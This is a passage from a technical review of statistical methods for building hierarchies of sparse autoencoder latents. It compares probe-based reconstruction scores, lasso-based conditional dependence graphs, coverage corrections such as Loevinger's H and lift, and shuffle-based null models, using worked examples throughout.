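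The example supports using coverage as a filter, although the share of the "Monday" latent's firing that latent 4002 covers is not reported. It also shows that a high rank is weak evidence of a shared concept, because similar spelling can also produce a high rank.

### Why the child's encoder cannot replace the probe

Training a probe may seem unnecessary, since the child's encoder vector already detects the child. But a good detector for a special case has to ignore what that case shares with its relatives. If the encoder for "dog" responded strongly to the "animal" direction, the latent would also fire on cats and horses. In their simplified model, Cao and colleagues find that after training the child's encoder vector is approximately

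$$w_c \approx d_c - k\,d_p.$$

Its product with the parent's decoder direction is then $k - k = 0$. If the encoder were used for scoring, a genuine parent and a spurious one would therefore both score close to zero.

The derivation is less general than it looks, because it constrains only the encoder's overlap with $d_c^*$, and many other vectors would satisfy that constraint. But the intuition is sound, and encoders differ substantially from decoders in practice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) finds median angles of 24° to 50° between a latent's encoder and decoder, depending on the SAE family.

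The same reasoning creates a problem for the probe. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, the child fires exactly when $w_c \cdot x + b_c > 0$, so its encoder is already a perfect linear classifier of its firings. A probe trained on enough of these firings, with little restriction on its weights, should approach the encoder that Cao and colleagues rejected. This holds less strongly in a TopK SAE, because the activation needed to fire varies from token to token.

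A strong penalty on large weights has the opposite effect. It pushes the probe towards the difference between the average activation on the child's tokens and the average on all others, and this difference can include the parent's direction. The score may therefore depend on the probe's training as well as on the two latents.

### What the probe measures

Chanin and colleagues labeled words by their first letter, which can be checked without an SAE, so they could use probes to find a latent's errors. One latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" had an F1 score of only 0.81, and none of the SAEs they tested matched the probes' accuracy on first letters. Latents in very sparse SAEs tended to miss many valid cases, while those in less sparse SAEs fired on too many invalid ones.

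Cao and colleagues have no such outside reference, because they use the child's own firings as the probe's training labels. If a "dog" latent misses poodles and fires on "hot dog", the probe learns to treat poodles as non-dogs and hot dogs as dogs, and its direction represents this faulty concept. A parent can match that direction well without matching the concept a reader would infer from the child's label.

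Even with perfect labels, a classifier's weights depend on more than the direction of a concept. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains the same issue for classifiers that decode brain recordings, whose raw weights combine the signal with the covariance of the data (how the measurements vary together). A classifier may give weight to a measurement only because it helps cancel noise, or give little weight to an informative one because it is noisy.

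This requirement can penalise general parents. Suppose that "dog" tokens differ from other tokens by one unit along the "animal" direction and one unit along a perpendicular direction specific to dogs, and that the variance is 4 along the "animal" direction, because other animals also activate it, and 1 along the dog direction. A standard linear probe divides the difference along each direction by the variance along that direction, giving weights of 0.25 and 1. The probe's cosine with "animal" is then only 0.24, whereas the difference between the groups has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal".

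The brain study corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance, which in the example restores equal weights. Without such a correction, many probes would give latent 3098 little weight even if it were meaningful, because it lies close to the direction of greatest variance.

### Ranks, angles and scale

In their larger tests, Cao and colleagues replace the score with a rank. A pair passes if both latents are among the five whose decoder directions best match the probe. This avoids choosing a minimum cosine, but five is still a threshold, and its strictness depends on the other latents in the dictionary. If an SAE has separate latents for every day of the week, several of them may match the "Monday" probe better than a general time latent does. A larger dictionary is likely to contain more such latents, so the same parent and child could pass in a small SAE and fail in a large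 one.

A rank requirement also sets no minimum cosine. Among 24,576 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, the five closest to a given direction would have cosines of roughly 0.13 or more with it. Chanin and colleagues used an absolute cutoff of 0.025 when looking for latents that had taken over part of a first-letter concept, but they chose it by inspecting the data.

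Using the cosines directly would raise other problems. Cao and colleagues found that, across all pairs with a coverage of exactly 1, the cosine between parent and child decoders averaged 0.060 in a flat TopK SAE and 0.044 in a Tree SAE. Many of these pairs may be spurious, but genuine pairs could plausibly be nearly perpendicular too. If two decoders are exactly perpendicular, the reconstruction score cannot exceed 0.71, because improving the match to one worsens the match to the other. Scores close to 1 require nearly identical decoders; a score of 0.95, for example, requires a cosine of at least 0.8 between them.

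*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) measured this geometry for concepts from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. The vectors for a concept and its parent had an average cosine of about 0.72, and the difference between them was almost perpendicular to the parent. The vector for "dog", for example, is roughly the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part specific to dogs.

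Suppose an SAE learns this structure perfectly, with one latent for the animal part and another for the dog-specific part, and that the probe finds the complete "dog" vector. The score still depends on the relative lengths of the two parts:

| Length of dog-specific part, relative to animal part | Cosine for "animal" latent | Cosine for "dog" latent | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
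| 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The middle row corresponds to the average cosine of 0.72. "Animal" is a true parent in all three rows, but only the middle row would pass a cutoff of 0.5. If the probe instead found only the dog-specific part, the parent's cosine and the score would both be zero.

A cosine also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for the word "short" whose cosine with the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main "S" latent's. But on the token "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent typically did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. Removing that direction from the latent eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling answer. A parent with a low cosine could likewise contribute a large part of its child's concept.

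Shen and colleagues include activation strength and avoid the probe entirely. They also require coverage, but they then check how closely the parent's contribution to the reconstruction matches the child's. For a single parent, their score is

$$S_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_c(x)d_c - f_p(x)d_p \rVert^2 \mid c \text{ fires}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f_c(x)^2 \mid c \text{ fires}\right]}.$$

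This would heavily penalise the time latent's match with political words if its activations there were in a direction unrelated to the child's. But it makes perpendicular parents impossible, because the score cannot exceed $k^2$. At the flat SAE's average $k$ of 0.060, the maximum score is 0.0036. In Shen and colleagues' worked example from their own SAE, the best single parent of a latent for references to appellants in lawsuits scores 0.25, which requires a decoder cosine of about 0.5. Their test therefore favours a parent that resembles the child's decoder, while Cao and colleagues' test allows the parent to supply a part that the child's decoder lacks.

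Shen and colleagues also warn that similar decoders can create false edges, since duplicate latents match each other perfectly. They therefore require the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide. The reconstruction condition has no such requirement.

### Association and cost

Agreement in direction could still reflect association. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), a model built only from word co-occurrence reproduced the perpendicular pattern between parent concepts and what distinguishes their children. Replacing the true parents with shuffled ones disrupted the pattern, so the geometry carries information about hierarchy, but it isn't independent of co-occurrence. A directional test can catch a parent whose weak firings are an artifact of the SAE, but it may be less effective against an association that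 the network itself has learned.

Training SAEs to satisfy the condition doesn't guarantee sensible edges either. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Tree SAEs still contain pairs that violate the condition. Shen and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of Tree SAE edges, and it accepted only 23.25% as semantically valid.

Testing every pair in a large dictionary takes only one probe per child, because the probe doesn't depend on the parent. A dictionary of 131,000 latents has about 17 billion ordered pairs but needs at most 131,000 probes. Applying a coverage-like filter first reduces the number further. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) used correlations between activations to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from an SAE of this size, and testing them would take at most 114,762 probes. The test of flat SAEs by Cao and colleagues needed at most 2,000 probes per SAE.

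The probes can also share computation if they are trained together. This involves matrix multiplications about the size of the SAE's encoder, so a pass over the data should need less compute than a pass of SAE training. Cao and colleagues trained a Tree SAE with 24,576 latents on 500 million tokens in under three GPU-hours.

Rare children are harder to test this way. A latent that fires once every 50,000 tokens fires only 20 times in a million tokens, and collecting 1,000 firings would take about 50 million. Twenty firings are enough for a rough estimate of coverage, but far too few to determine a direction in 768 dimensions reliably.

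## Accounting for all other latents before drawing an edge

Coverage and the reconstruction condition both test one pair of latents at a time. But two latents can fire together because of a third, and counts from that pair alone can't show this. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, therefore links two latents only if they remain related after accounting for the others.

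### Direct and indirect relations

Take the "animal", "dog" and "poodle" latents again, with the same firing rates but without errors, so that "animal" fires on every "dog" token and "dog" on every "poodle" token. "Animal" then covers "poodle" fully, and a coverage rule draws an edge between them. The picture changes once "dog" is taken into account:

| Latents that fire | Tokens | Share on which "animal" fires |
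|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "poodle" | 200 | 1 |
| "dog" without "poodle" | 1,800 | 1 |
| Neither | 998,000 | 0.018 |

When "dog" fires, "animal" always fires, whether or not "poodle" does. "Animal" and "poodle" are conditionally independent given "dog", so their relation is indirect. The relation between "dog" and "poodle" is direct because it remains after conditioning on "animal". Among tokens where "animal" fires, "dog" fires on every "poodle" token but on only 9% of the rest.

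Whether two latents are directly related depends on which other latents the SAE has. In an SAE with no "dog" latent, "animal" and "poodle" would have a direct relation, even though the underlying network is the same.

### Where transitive reduction disagrees

Transitive reduction, the last step in the pipeline of Grandien and colleagues, also deletes the edge from "animal" to "poodle", but only because a path through "dog" already connects them, regardless of the probabilities. Grandien and colleagues justify this by noting that the extra edge clutters the hierarchy without changing which latents can be reached from which. Coverage matters only in the earlier step, where the threshold determines which edges exist.

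The two approaches can therefore disagree. Suppose 160 of the 2,000 "dog" tokens come from "hot dog", and "animal" correctly does not fire on them. "Animal" then covers "dog" at 0.92 and "poodle" at 1. With a threshold of 0.9, transitive reduction still deletes the edge from "animal" to "poodle". But among the "dog" tokens, "animal" fires on all the "poodle" tokens and only 91% of the others, so "poodle" carries extra information about "animal", and a conditional method with enough data would keep the edge. Transitive reduction gives the better hierarchy here, because the extra dependence comes from the "dog" latent mistakenly firing on "hot dog".

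Association produces the opposite disagreement, where transitive reduction keeps an edge that a conditional method drops. Suppose "cow" fires on 1,000 images, 500 of them with "farm" and 500 with "alpine meadow", and these two never fire together. "Field" fires on 95% of "farm" images and 95% of "alpine meadow" images, whether or not "cow" fires, so it covers "cow" at 0.95. "Farm" and "alpine meadow" each cover "cow" at only 0.5, so there is no path through them, and transitive reduction keeps the edge from "field" to "cow". A conditional method drops the edge because, once "farm" and "alpine meadow" are known, "cow" gives no further information about "field".

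This is the best argument for the conditional view, although it holds only if the dictionary has latents for the shared context.

### One regression per latent

Counting can't settle whether two latents are independent given 131,000 others, because almost every combination of firings is too rare. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, replace the counting with one regression per variable. Applied to latents, the regression predicts latent $a$ from all the others:

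$$\hat{\theta}^a = \arg\min_{\theta:\,\theta_a = 0}\ \frac{1}{n}\lVert X_a - X\theta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\theta_k|.$$

$X_a$ lists the activations of latent $a$ on $n$ inputs, $X$ holds those of every latent, and the condition $\theta_a = 0$ stops the latent from predicting itself. The last term, the lasso penalty, sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the latents with nonzero coefficients are the neighbours of $a$. In the error-free chain, the best unpenalized prediction of "animal" is 0.018 + 0.982 × "dog" + 0 × "poodle", so "poodle" is not a neighbour.

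If variables are jointly normal, a zero coefficient in the unpenalised regression means that two variables are conditionally independent given all the others. SAE activations are mostly zero, so they are far from normal, and a zero coefficient means only that a latent adds nothing to a *linear* prediction. If some images in the example showed both a farm and an alpine meadow, a linear prediction of "field" would add both contributions and come out too high. "Cow" could then get a nonzero coefficient only because it corrects that error.

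Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on new data selects too many neighbours. In their example, only one pair of variables is related, yet the probability of estimating the wrong neighbours for a variable in that pair tends to 1 as the data and the number of variables grow. This choice of $\lambda$ can let in a few irrelevant predictors because they barely hurt the predictions, but each one adds a false edge.

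Each pair of latents also appears in two regressions, which can give different results. *Selective Inference for Sparse Graphs via Neighborhood Selection* (2023) describes an "OR" rule, which draws an edge if either variable's regression selects the other. A stricter "AND" rule requires both regressions to do so.

### Calibrating the graph against shuffled data

The workshop paper adapts this method to Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The estimator first screens pairs of latents by their support (the inputs on which each latent fires) to limit the candidate predictors. It then fits the lasso regressions and calibrates the edges against a null model by resampling.

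A LessWrong post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, describes a closely related procedure in more detail. Its main experiment used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 10 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and text from FineWeb, a large web corpus. On average, about 134 latents fired per token. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the SAE on random sequences, with 200 activation samples per latent.
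2. Correlate the latents' activations, filter out correlations that chance could explain, and keep a limited number of top candidates for each latent.
3. Fit a lasso regression for each latent on its candidates, trying a range of penalties.
4. Keep an edge only if both regressions select it.
5. Repeat all this on 30 random samples, each paired with a shuffled copy.
6. Keep the edges that recur more often than the shuffled copies would predict.

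The shuffle reorders each latent's activations independently, which preserves how often and how strongly each latent fires but destroys all relations between latents. It is a weak null model, and stricter ones preserve some of the shared context.

| Samples in which an edge appears, at least | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
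| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration is necessary because chance could account for nearly all the edges that appear at least once (first row). Requiring two appearances brings the estimated share of false edges below the post's limit of 10% and leaves 57,047 edges. These connect about one in 150,000 possible pairs, so each latent has fewer than one neighbour on average.

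"False" here means only that shuffled data could produce the edge. An indirect relation doesn't arise by chance, so if the regression fails to remove it, shuffling the data won't reveal it.

The edges also vary between samples despite the low error rate. About 91% of the 57,047 edges appear in fewer than 10 of the 30 samples. Many of these may be real relations that are too weak to detect reliably from so little data, but a single run would miss most of them.

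The author closely examined the 302 edges found in all 30 samples. They connect 227 latents, 98 of which form one large component. Several smaller components, with five to nine latents each, have clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns, negations, and "has been" followed by particular words. Many tiny groups appeared to be mostly duplicate latents, which the author removed. This is decent evidence of modularity, but not of hierarchy, because a group of latents for possessive pronouns in different contexts looks more like siblings than a parent with its children.

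The workshop paper reports broadly similar graphs on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, biology text associated with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The graphs are sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods link latents with related meanings. Neither the cosine between decoder directions nor the raw correlation between activations explains the graphs well. The correlation result matters more here, because the regressions would have been unnecessary if raw correlation had predicted the edges.

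The procedure in the post runs regressions only on pairs that pass a correlation screening, which limits what it can find, as its author acknowledges. This is a particular problem for hierarchies. When a parent fires on all of a rare child's tokens, their correlation is roughly the square root of the ratio of the child's firing rate to the parent's. For "animal" and "dog" it is 0.31, but for a parent that fires 10,000 times as often as its child it is only 0.01. Such a child may not make the parent's list of top candidates, in which case the AND rule excludes the edge. The length of that list also caps the number of children a parent can have.

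### From neighbours to parents

Conditional dependence is symmetric, so the edges have no direction. The edges between "animal" and "dog" and between "dog" and "poodle" would look the same if "dog" were the parent of both other latents. The post leaves open what hierarchy, if any, such graphs can reveal. One could require high coverage in one direction and treat the more frequent latent as the parent. This would again need a coverage threshold, but for far fewer pairs.

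Conditioning on all the other latents also creates problems. The ones below come from calculations on invented latents, and they may be milder or worse in real SAEs.

Accounting for other latents can create negative edges between siblings. Suppose "dog" and "cat" each fire on 2,000 tokens, all within the 20,000 "animal" tokens, and never together. Across the whole corpus their correlation is only −0.002, because they would share just four tokens by chance. Among "animal" tokens, however, "dog" fires on 11% of those without "cat" and none of those with it, which gives a correlation of −0.11. A graph that ignores signs would link the two as if they were positively related.

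Screening by shared firings would hide this pair. But siblings that share 20 tokens could pass the screen, because 20 is five times what chance predicts. Their edge would still be negative, because one would expect two unrelated latents within "animal" to share 200. A negative edge between two latents with a common positive neighbour suggests that they are siblings, so the sign can be useful.

A latent can also lose the edge to its parent if its children fully account for it. Suppose five breed latents fire on 400 tokens each and together cover every "dog" token exactly once. The breeds then predict "dog" perfectly, and "animal" adds no information. In the regression for "dog", the lasso selects the breeds, which each have a correlation of 0.45 with "dog", and gives "animal" a coefficient of zero. In the regression for "animal", the lasso selects "dog" because it is the best single summary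 of the five breeds. The OR rule therefore keeps the edge between "animal" and "dog", but the AND rule deletes it, which disconnects "dog" and all its breeds from "animal".

Meinshausen and Bühlmann exclude such cases by assuming that every variable has some variation that the others can't predict. Without this assumption, the data may not determine a unique set of edges. A dictionary that splits a parent latent's concept neatly into special cases comes close to violating it, which can make it harder to determine which edges the parent should have.

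### Comparing whole sets of parents

Shen and colleagues also reject pairwise scores, but they apply their tests of coverage and contribution to complete sets of candidate parents instead of conditioning on the entire dictionary. All the parents in a set must fire together on most of the child's tokens, which rules out mutually exclusive siblings. The set must also match the child better than competing sets by a margin. In a toy model with known parents, the method rejected all 32 plausible but wrong answers they built, including indirect ancestors and incomplete sets of parents.

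Their latent for references to appellants in lawsuits shows that a pairwise score can miss how closely several parents together match a child. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. All three fire on 442 of the child's 484 tokens and on only six other tokens. The child is therefore close to the intersection of its parents, although it fires on at most 38% of any one parent's tokens. The score for matching the child is 0.55 for all three parents together, 0.45 for the best pair, and 0.25 for the best single parent.

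On one fixed dictionary, choosing whole sets instead of separate edges raised the share of multi-parent relations that held up on new activations from 34.80% to 66.13%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method selects for much the same predictive relation that the test measures. A post-hoc baseline for a flat SAE, which searched the same range of graphs, did reasonably well on a more independent test in which a language model judged 69% of its single-parent relations and 58% of its multi-parent relations meaningful.

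### The choice of corpus

Every coefficient describes how the latents behave on a particular corpus. In the workshop paper, the graphs for FineWeb and WMDP-bio share some organisation, but each also has structure of its own.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a regression can only detect relations between latents that vary. Suppose a "biology" latent fires with equal strength on every token of a biology corpus. It has no variation to explain, so the regression gives it no edges, even though it should be the parent of many latents in that corpus. Coverage instead wrongly makes every other latent its child. The biology latent does vary in general web text, but latents for particular proteins may fire too rarely there to study. A broad corpus is therefore better for studying the upper levels of a hierarchy, and a narrow one for the lower levels.

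Resampling doesn't test for this, since every sample comes from the same corpus. The post makes the related point that stability in this sense doesn't show whether the latents are faithful to the model. One could keep only the edges found in several corpora, but this would discard real relations between latents that some of those corpora rarely activate.

Dependence on the corpus can be useful for mapping one field. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) first filters a large SAE's latents down to domain-specific concepts, partly by contrasting their activations, and then builds graphs from the rest. But filtering before a regression would change which relations count as direct. If the filter removed "dog" as too generic for a corpus on poodle genetics, "animal" and "poodle" would be linked directly.

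## How much co-firing chance and shared context produce

A coverage of 0.95 is hard to judge without knowing what coverage two unrelated latents would reach. A null model provides this baseline by generating firing patterns that lack the relation being tested but keep some other properties of the data. The choice of which properties to keep is important because latents can also fire together by chance or because they share a topic.

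### What independence predicts

The simplest null model assumes that latents fire independently. A parent then fires on a child's inputs as often as it fires anywhere else:

$$P(p \mid c) = P(p).$$

Expected coverage is therefore the parent's firing rate. "Animal" fires on 2% of tokens, so if the two latents were independent, it would fire on about 40 of the 2,000 "dog" tokens, far below the 1,900 in the example. But a latent that fires on 90% of tokens has an expected coverage of 0.9 for every other latent, which is the threshold Grandien and colleagues use.

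O'Neill and colleagues use a looser threshold, keeping any score of at least 0.1, which is easier to reach by chance. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* counts a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Every dense latent would therefore, on average, pass the 0.1 threshold as a parent of every other latent, even if they were unrelated.

This problem also arises in retail analysis. Analysts score rules of the form "a basket that contains X also contains Y" by their confidence, which is the same quantity as coverage with X as the child and Y as the parent. In *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, Hahsler and Hornik (2008) used item frequencies from a month of sales at a grocery store to simulate about 9,700 baskets in which all 169 product categories were independent. Confidence still rose steadily with the frequency of Y. The same effect dominated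 the scores in the store's real data.

### Correcting for the parent's firing rate

One correction counts exceptions. In the example, "dog" fires without "animal" on 100 tokens, while independence predicts 2,000 × 0.98 = 1,960. The share of expected exceptions that are missing is 1 − 100/1,960, or about 0.95. In general,

$$H = 1 - \frac{P(c \text{ without } p)}{P(c)\,P(\text{no } p)} = \frac{P(p \mid c) - P(p)}{1 - P(p)}.$$

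Dividing the numerator and denominator of the fraction by $P(c)$ leaves $(1 - P(p \mid c))/(1 - P(p))$, which gives the second form. The score is 0 when $p$ and $c$ are independent and 1 when there are no exceptions.

This is Loevinger's H, which psychologists use to check whether the items on a questionnaire form a scale. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* explains it in terms of Guttman errors, in which a person endorses a difficult item but not an easier one. A child that fires without its parent is the same kind of error. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* gives a second definition, the covariance of two items divided by the largest covariance possible given their frequencies. For a parent that fires more often than its child, that maximum is $P(c)(1 - P(p))$, so the two definitions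 give the same value.

A more familiar correction is lift, which divides coverage by the parent's firing rate. It equals 1 under independence. The two corrections behave very differently at the same coverage of 0.95:

| Parent's firing rate | H | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 0 | 1 |

Lift is a poor guide to hierarchy because it favors rare parents. It cannot exceed one over the parent's firing rate, so a common parent never has a high lift. In the earlier example, "poodle" fires on 200 tokens and shares 190 of them with "dog". As a candidate parent of "dog", "poodle" has a coverage of only 0.095 and an H of about 0.09, but its lift is 475, ten times that of "animal". Lift is also symmetric, so it is just as high when "dog" is the candidate parent of "poodle".

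Rare latents also get high lifts by chance. Hahsler and Hornik consider two independent items that each appear in 1% of 10,000 baskets. On average they share one basket, but they have a 26% chance of sharing two or more, which gives a lift of at least 2. Their alternative, hyper-lift, divides the shared count by a high quantile of the counts that chance would produce instead of by the average. The 99% quantile here is 4, so three shared baskets give a lift of 3 but a hyper-lift of 0.75.

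For most latents, the correction in H changes almost nothing. Requiring $H \geq 0.9$ is the same as requiring a coverage of at least $0.9 + 0.1\,P(p)$, which is 0.902 for a parent that fires on 2% of inputs and 0.95 for one that fires on half of them. H is also 1 whenever coverage is 1, however often the parent fires. Correcting for firing rate would therefore not have removed the uninterpretable latent reported by Cao and colleagues, which fires on 20% of tokens and covers most of its candidate children perfectly.

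### What a high parent–child ratio shows

Independence also inflates the ratio that O'Neill and colleagues use as evidence of hierarchy, which compares how often children fire with their parent and with each other. Suppose a parent has firing rate $f_p$ and its children all have firing rate $f_c$. Over $N$ independent inputs,

$$R \approx \frac{N f_p f_c}{N f_c f_c} = \frac{f_p}{f_c}.$$

If latents fire independently, the ratio equals the parent's firing rate divided by a child's. For example, if "animal", "dog" and "cat" were independent, with "cat" as common as "dog", "animal" would share 40 tokens with each of the other two, and "dog" and "cat" would share 4, for a ratio of 10. The best astronomy SAEs had medians of about 11, so parents that fire 11 times as often as their children could explain those medians without any hierarchy. The method also points every edge from the more frequent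 latent to the rarer one, which by itself pushes the expected ratio above 1.

Dividing the ratio of parent–child to sibling co-firing by $f_p/f_c$ corrects for the parent firing more often than its children. The result compares the lift between parent and child with the lift between siblings. Suppose "animal" fires 10 times as often as each child and shares 1,900 tokens with each, while the children share 20 with each other. The raw ratio is 95 and the corrected ratio is 9.5, which is good evidence that the children are alternatives under a common parent.

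O'Neill and colleagues also compared co-firing within families to co-firing between them. In the smallest computer science SAE, co-firing was 8.35 times as high within families when they counted firings, but only 0.89 times as high when they weighted firings by activation strength. In the next larger SAE, the ratios were 7.33 and 1.07. Some excess in the counts is unavoidable because the procedure builds families out of latents that fire together. A fair baseline would be the ratios obtained by rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled abstracts.

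### How many edges chance would create

Averages do not settle how often an unrelated pair passes a threshold. Take the weakest case that Grandien and colleagues allow, a child with 20 firings, at least 18 of which it must share with its parent. If the parent fires on a share $q$ of inputs, the probability under independence is

$$\sum_{x=18}^{20} \binom{20}{x} q^x (1-q)^{20-x}.$$

In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the size that Cao and colleagues mostly used, each parent has 24,575 candidate children. If every one of them fired exactly 20 times, the expected numbers of false edges would be:

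| Parent's firing rate | Probability per child | Expected false children |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| 20% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 16,600 |

Chance is a serious problem only for parents that fire on around half of all inputs or more. A dictionary of this size has about 6 × 10⁸ ordered pairs, but even if every latent fired on 20% of inputs, the expected number of false edges in the whole graph would be only about 0.02. Sparsity also limits the number of very dense latents. In the CLIP SAEs of Grandien and colleagues, 64 latents fire on each image, so the firing rates of all 6,144 latents add up to 64, and at most 128 of them can fire on at least half the images.

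Independent firing therefore cannot explain why a latent that fires on 20% of tokens covers many others. In the Tree SAE example, the built-in gating might explain this, but similar latents in flat dictionaries need another explanation.

The calculation assumes that all 20 firings count equally. Scores that weight each firing by the child's activation make chance matches more likely. In an extreme case, three strong firings might account for 90% of a child's total activation. The parent then needs to fire only on those three inputs to reach a threshold of 0.9. If the parent fires on 20% of inputs, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.008, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹¹ under equal weighting. Among 6,143 candidate children with the same skew, the parent would gain about 49 by chance.

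### Context as a source of co-firing

The larger problem is that neighbouring tokens are not independent draws. Suppose the parent latent is active throughout one document in five and silent in the rest, so its firing rate is still 20%. If the child's 20 firings all come from two documents, the parent covers all of them whenever it is active in both. The probability of that is 0.2², or 0.04, which is about a billion times the figure in the table. The effective sample size for such a pair is the number of documents, not the number of firings.

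Images raise the same issue when researchers count firings by patch. For SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-4 E2B model, Grandien and colleagues build the graph from 50,000 images of 280 patches each. That is 14 million patches, but a single image could supply all 20 firings of a rare latent.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) offers a way to measure such persistence. It takes SAEs that encode chunks of text and checks how often a latent fires in two adjacent chunks of the same document. It then repeats the count with pairs of chunks from different documents, matched for length. The difference, averaged over latents, is

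$$\text{PersistenceLift} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \left(\hat{p}_{f,\text{same}} - \hat{p}_{f,\text{shuffled}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the set of latents with enough firings and $\hat{p}$ is the share of chunk pairs in which $f$ fires in both. The measure concerns one latent at a time, but it adapts easily to two. One can count how often the parent fires in the chunk *next to* the one where the child fires. If the parent is almost as common there as in the child's own chunk, the two latents probably share a document topic and little else.

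Latents also fire together because they respond to the same word. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that SAEs are organised around the most common short sequences of tokens in the input. It also finds that the activations for 38,000 prompts are very similar to those for single tokens, and that the prompt's own last token is often close to the best match. Two latents that both respond to the word "bank" will fire together wherever it appears, even if one is about rivers and the other about money.

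### Shuffles that preserve some context

Each of these sources of co-firing suggests a null model that holds it fixed.

The simplest version shuffles firings across the whole corpus, as the lasso procedure on LessWrong did. This destroys both the relations between latents and the tendency of each latent's firings to cluster in documents. For a single pair of latents, the shuffle is unnecessary because the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of any number of shared firings.

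Shuffling within documents moves a latent's firings only among tokens of the same document. This preserves how often each latent fires in each document but destroys the alignment between latents on particular tokens. If a pair fires together more often in the real data than after shuffling, a shared document can't fully explain the overlap. This test doesn't work for whole abstracts or images, because each document is a single input and there is nothing to rearrange. For those, researchers can shuffle within broader groups, such as papers from one subfield or photographs of farms, but they have to choose the groups.

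Shuffling within domains such as code, law or fiction is a compromise for text too. It preserves each latent's firing rate in each domain, but it mixes documents on different topics, so the null omits co-firing caused by a document's topic. Some spurious edges between latents for the same narrow topic will therefore pass.

One can instead shuffle a latent's firings only among occurrences of the same token. This preserves each latent's dependence on the current token but removes its dependence on the surrounding text. It would be a good test for a latent that responds to "the" in machine-learning papers, because its supposed parent, a latent for machine-learning text, is active on only some occurrences of "the". It is a bad test for the "Monday" and "time" latents, because if both fire on every occurrence of the token "Monday", every shuffled copy has the same overlap as the original.

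H extends to all of these. Writing $e$ for the coverage that a null model predicts, one replaces the parent's firing rate with it:

$$H_e = \frac{P(p \mid c) - e}{1 - e}.$$

### Keeping the counts on both sides

Shuffling each latent separately also changes how many latents fire on each input. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ has 64 active latents on practically every input, while a shuffled copy would mostly have between about 48 and 80. The SAE could never produce such patterns, because it keeps the 64 largest activations on each input.

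Ecologists face the same constraint with tables that record which species live at which sites. Common species and species-rich sites produce overlap even without any relation between species. Ecologists therefore randomise the table while preserving every row and column total. The Curveball algorithm of Strona and colleagues does this quickly. Applied to latents, it would pick two inputs at random, set aside the latents that fire on both, pool those that fire on only one, and redistribute the pool at random so that each input gets back as many latents as it contributed. After many such trades, the pattern is random except that every latent keeps its original firing count and every input keeps its original number of active latents.

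How much this matters depends on how much the number of active latents varies. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, compared Curveball with simpler null models on three datasets. They show that when entries are sparse, the expected overlap of two items with counts $d$ and $d'$ over $N$ inputs is approximately

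$$\frac{d\,d'}{N}(1 + \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the number of items per input, divided by the square of its mean. The plain shuffle leaves out $\rho$, so it underestimates chance overlap wherever some inputs are much more crowded than others.

| Dataset | $\rho$ | Links with both counts kept | Links with plain shuffle | Extra links from plain shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms that share gene families | 0.867 | 882 | 2,067 | 1,185 |
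| Countries that export the same products | 0.264 | 672 | 1,532 | 860 |
| Ingredients that share recipes | 0.021 | 373 | 293 | 0 |

The plain shuffle more than doubles the number of links in the first two datasets. In the third, where recipes all have similar numbers of ingredients, it adds none and misses 80. Catalano and Mantegna caution that the stricter null is a benchmark rather than the truth. They also tested a model that needs less computation and preserves both sets of counts only on average. It added no links in any dataset, but it missed 31% to 57% of those that Curveball found.

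A TopK SAE resembles the recipes, with $\rho$ close to zero. Competition lowers the expected overlap only slightly. If 6,144 equally common latents compete for 64 places, one latent's firing leaves 63 for the other 6,143, which reduces the expected coverage by about 1.5%. Preserving the totals does not capture competition between latents with similar content, which is the competition that matters for hierarchies.

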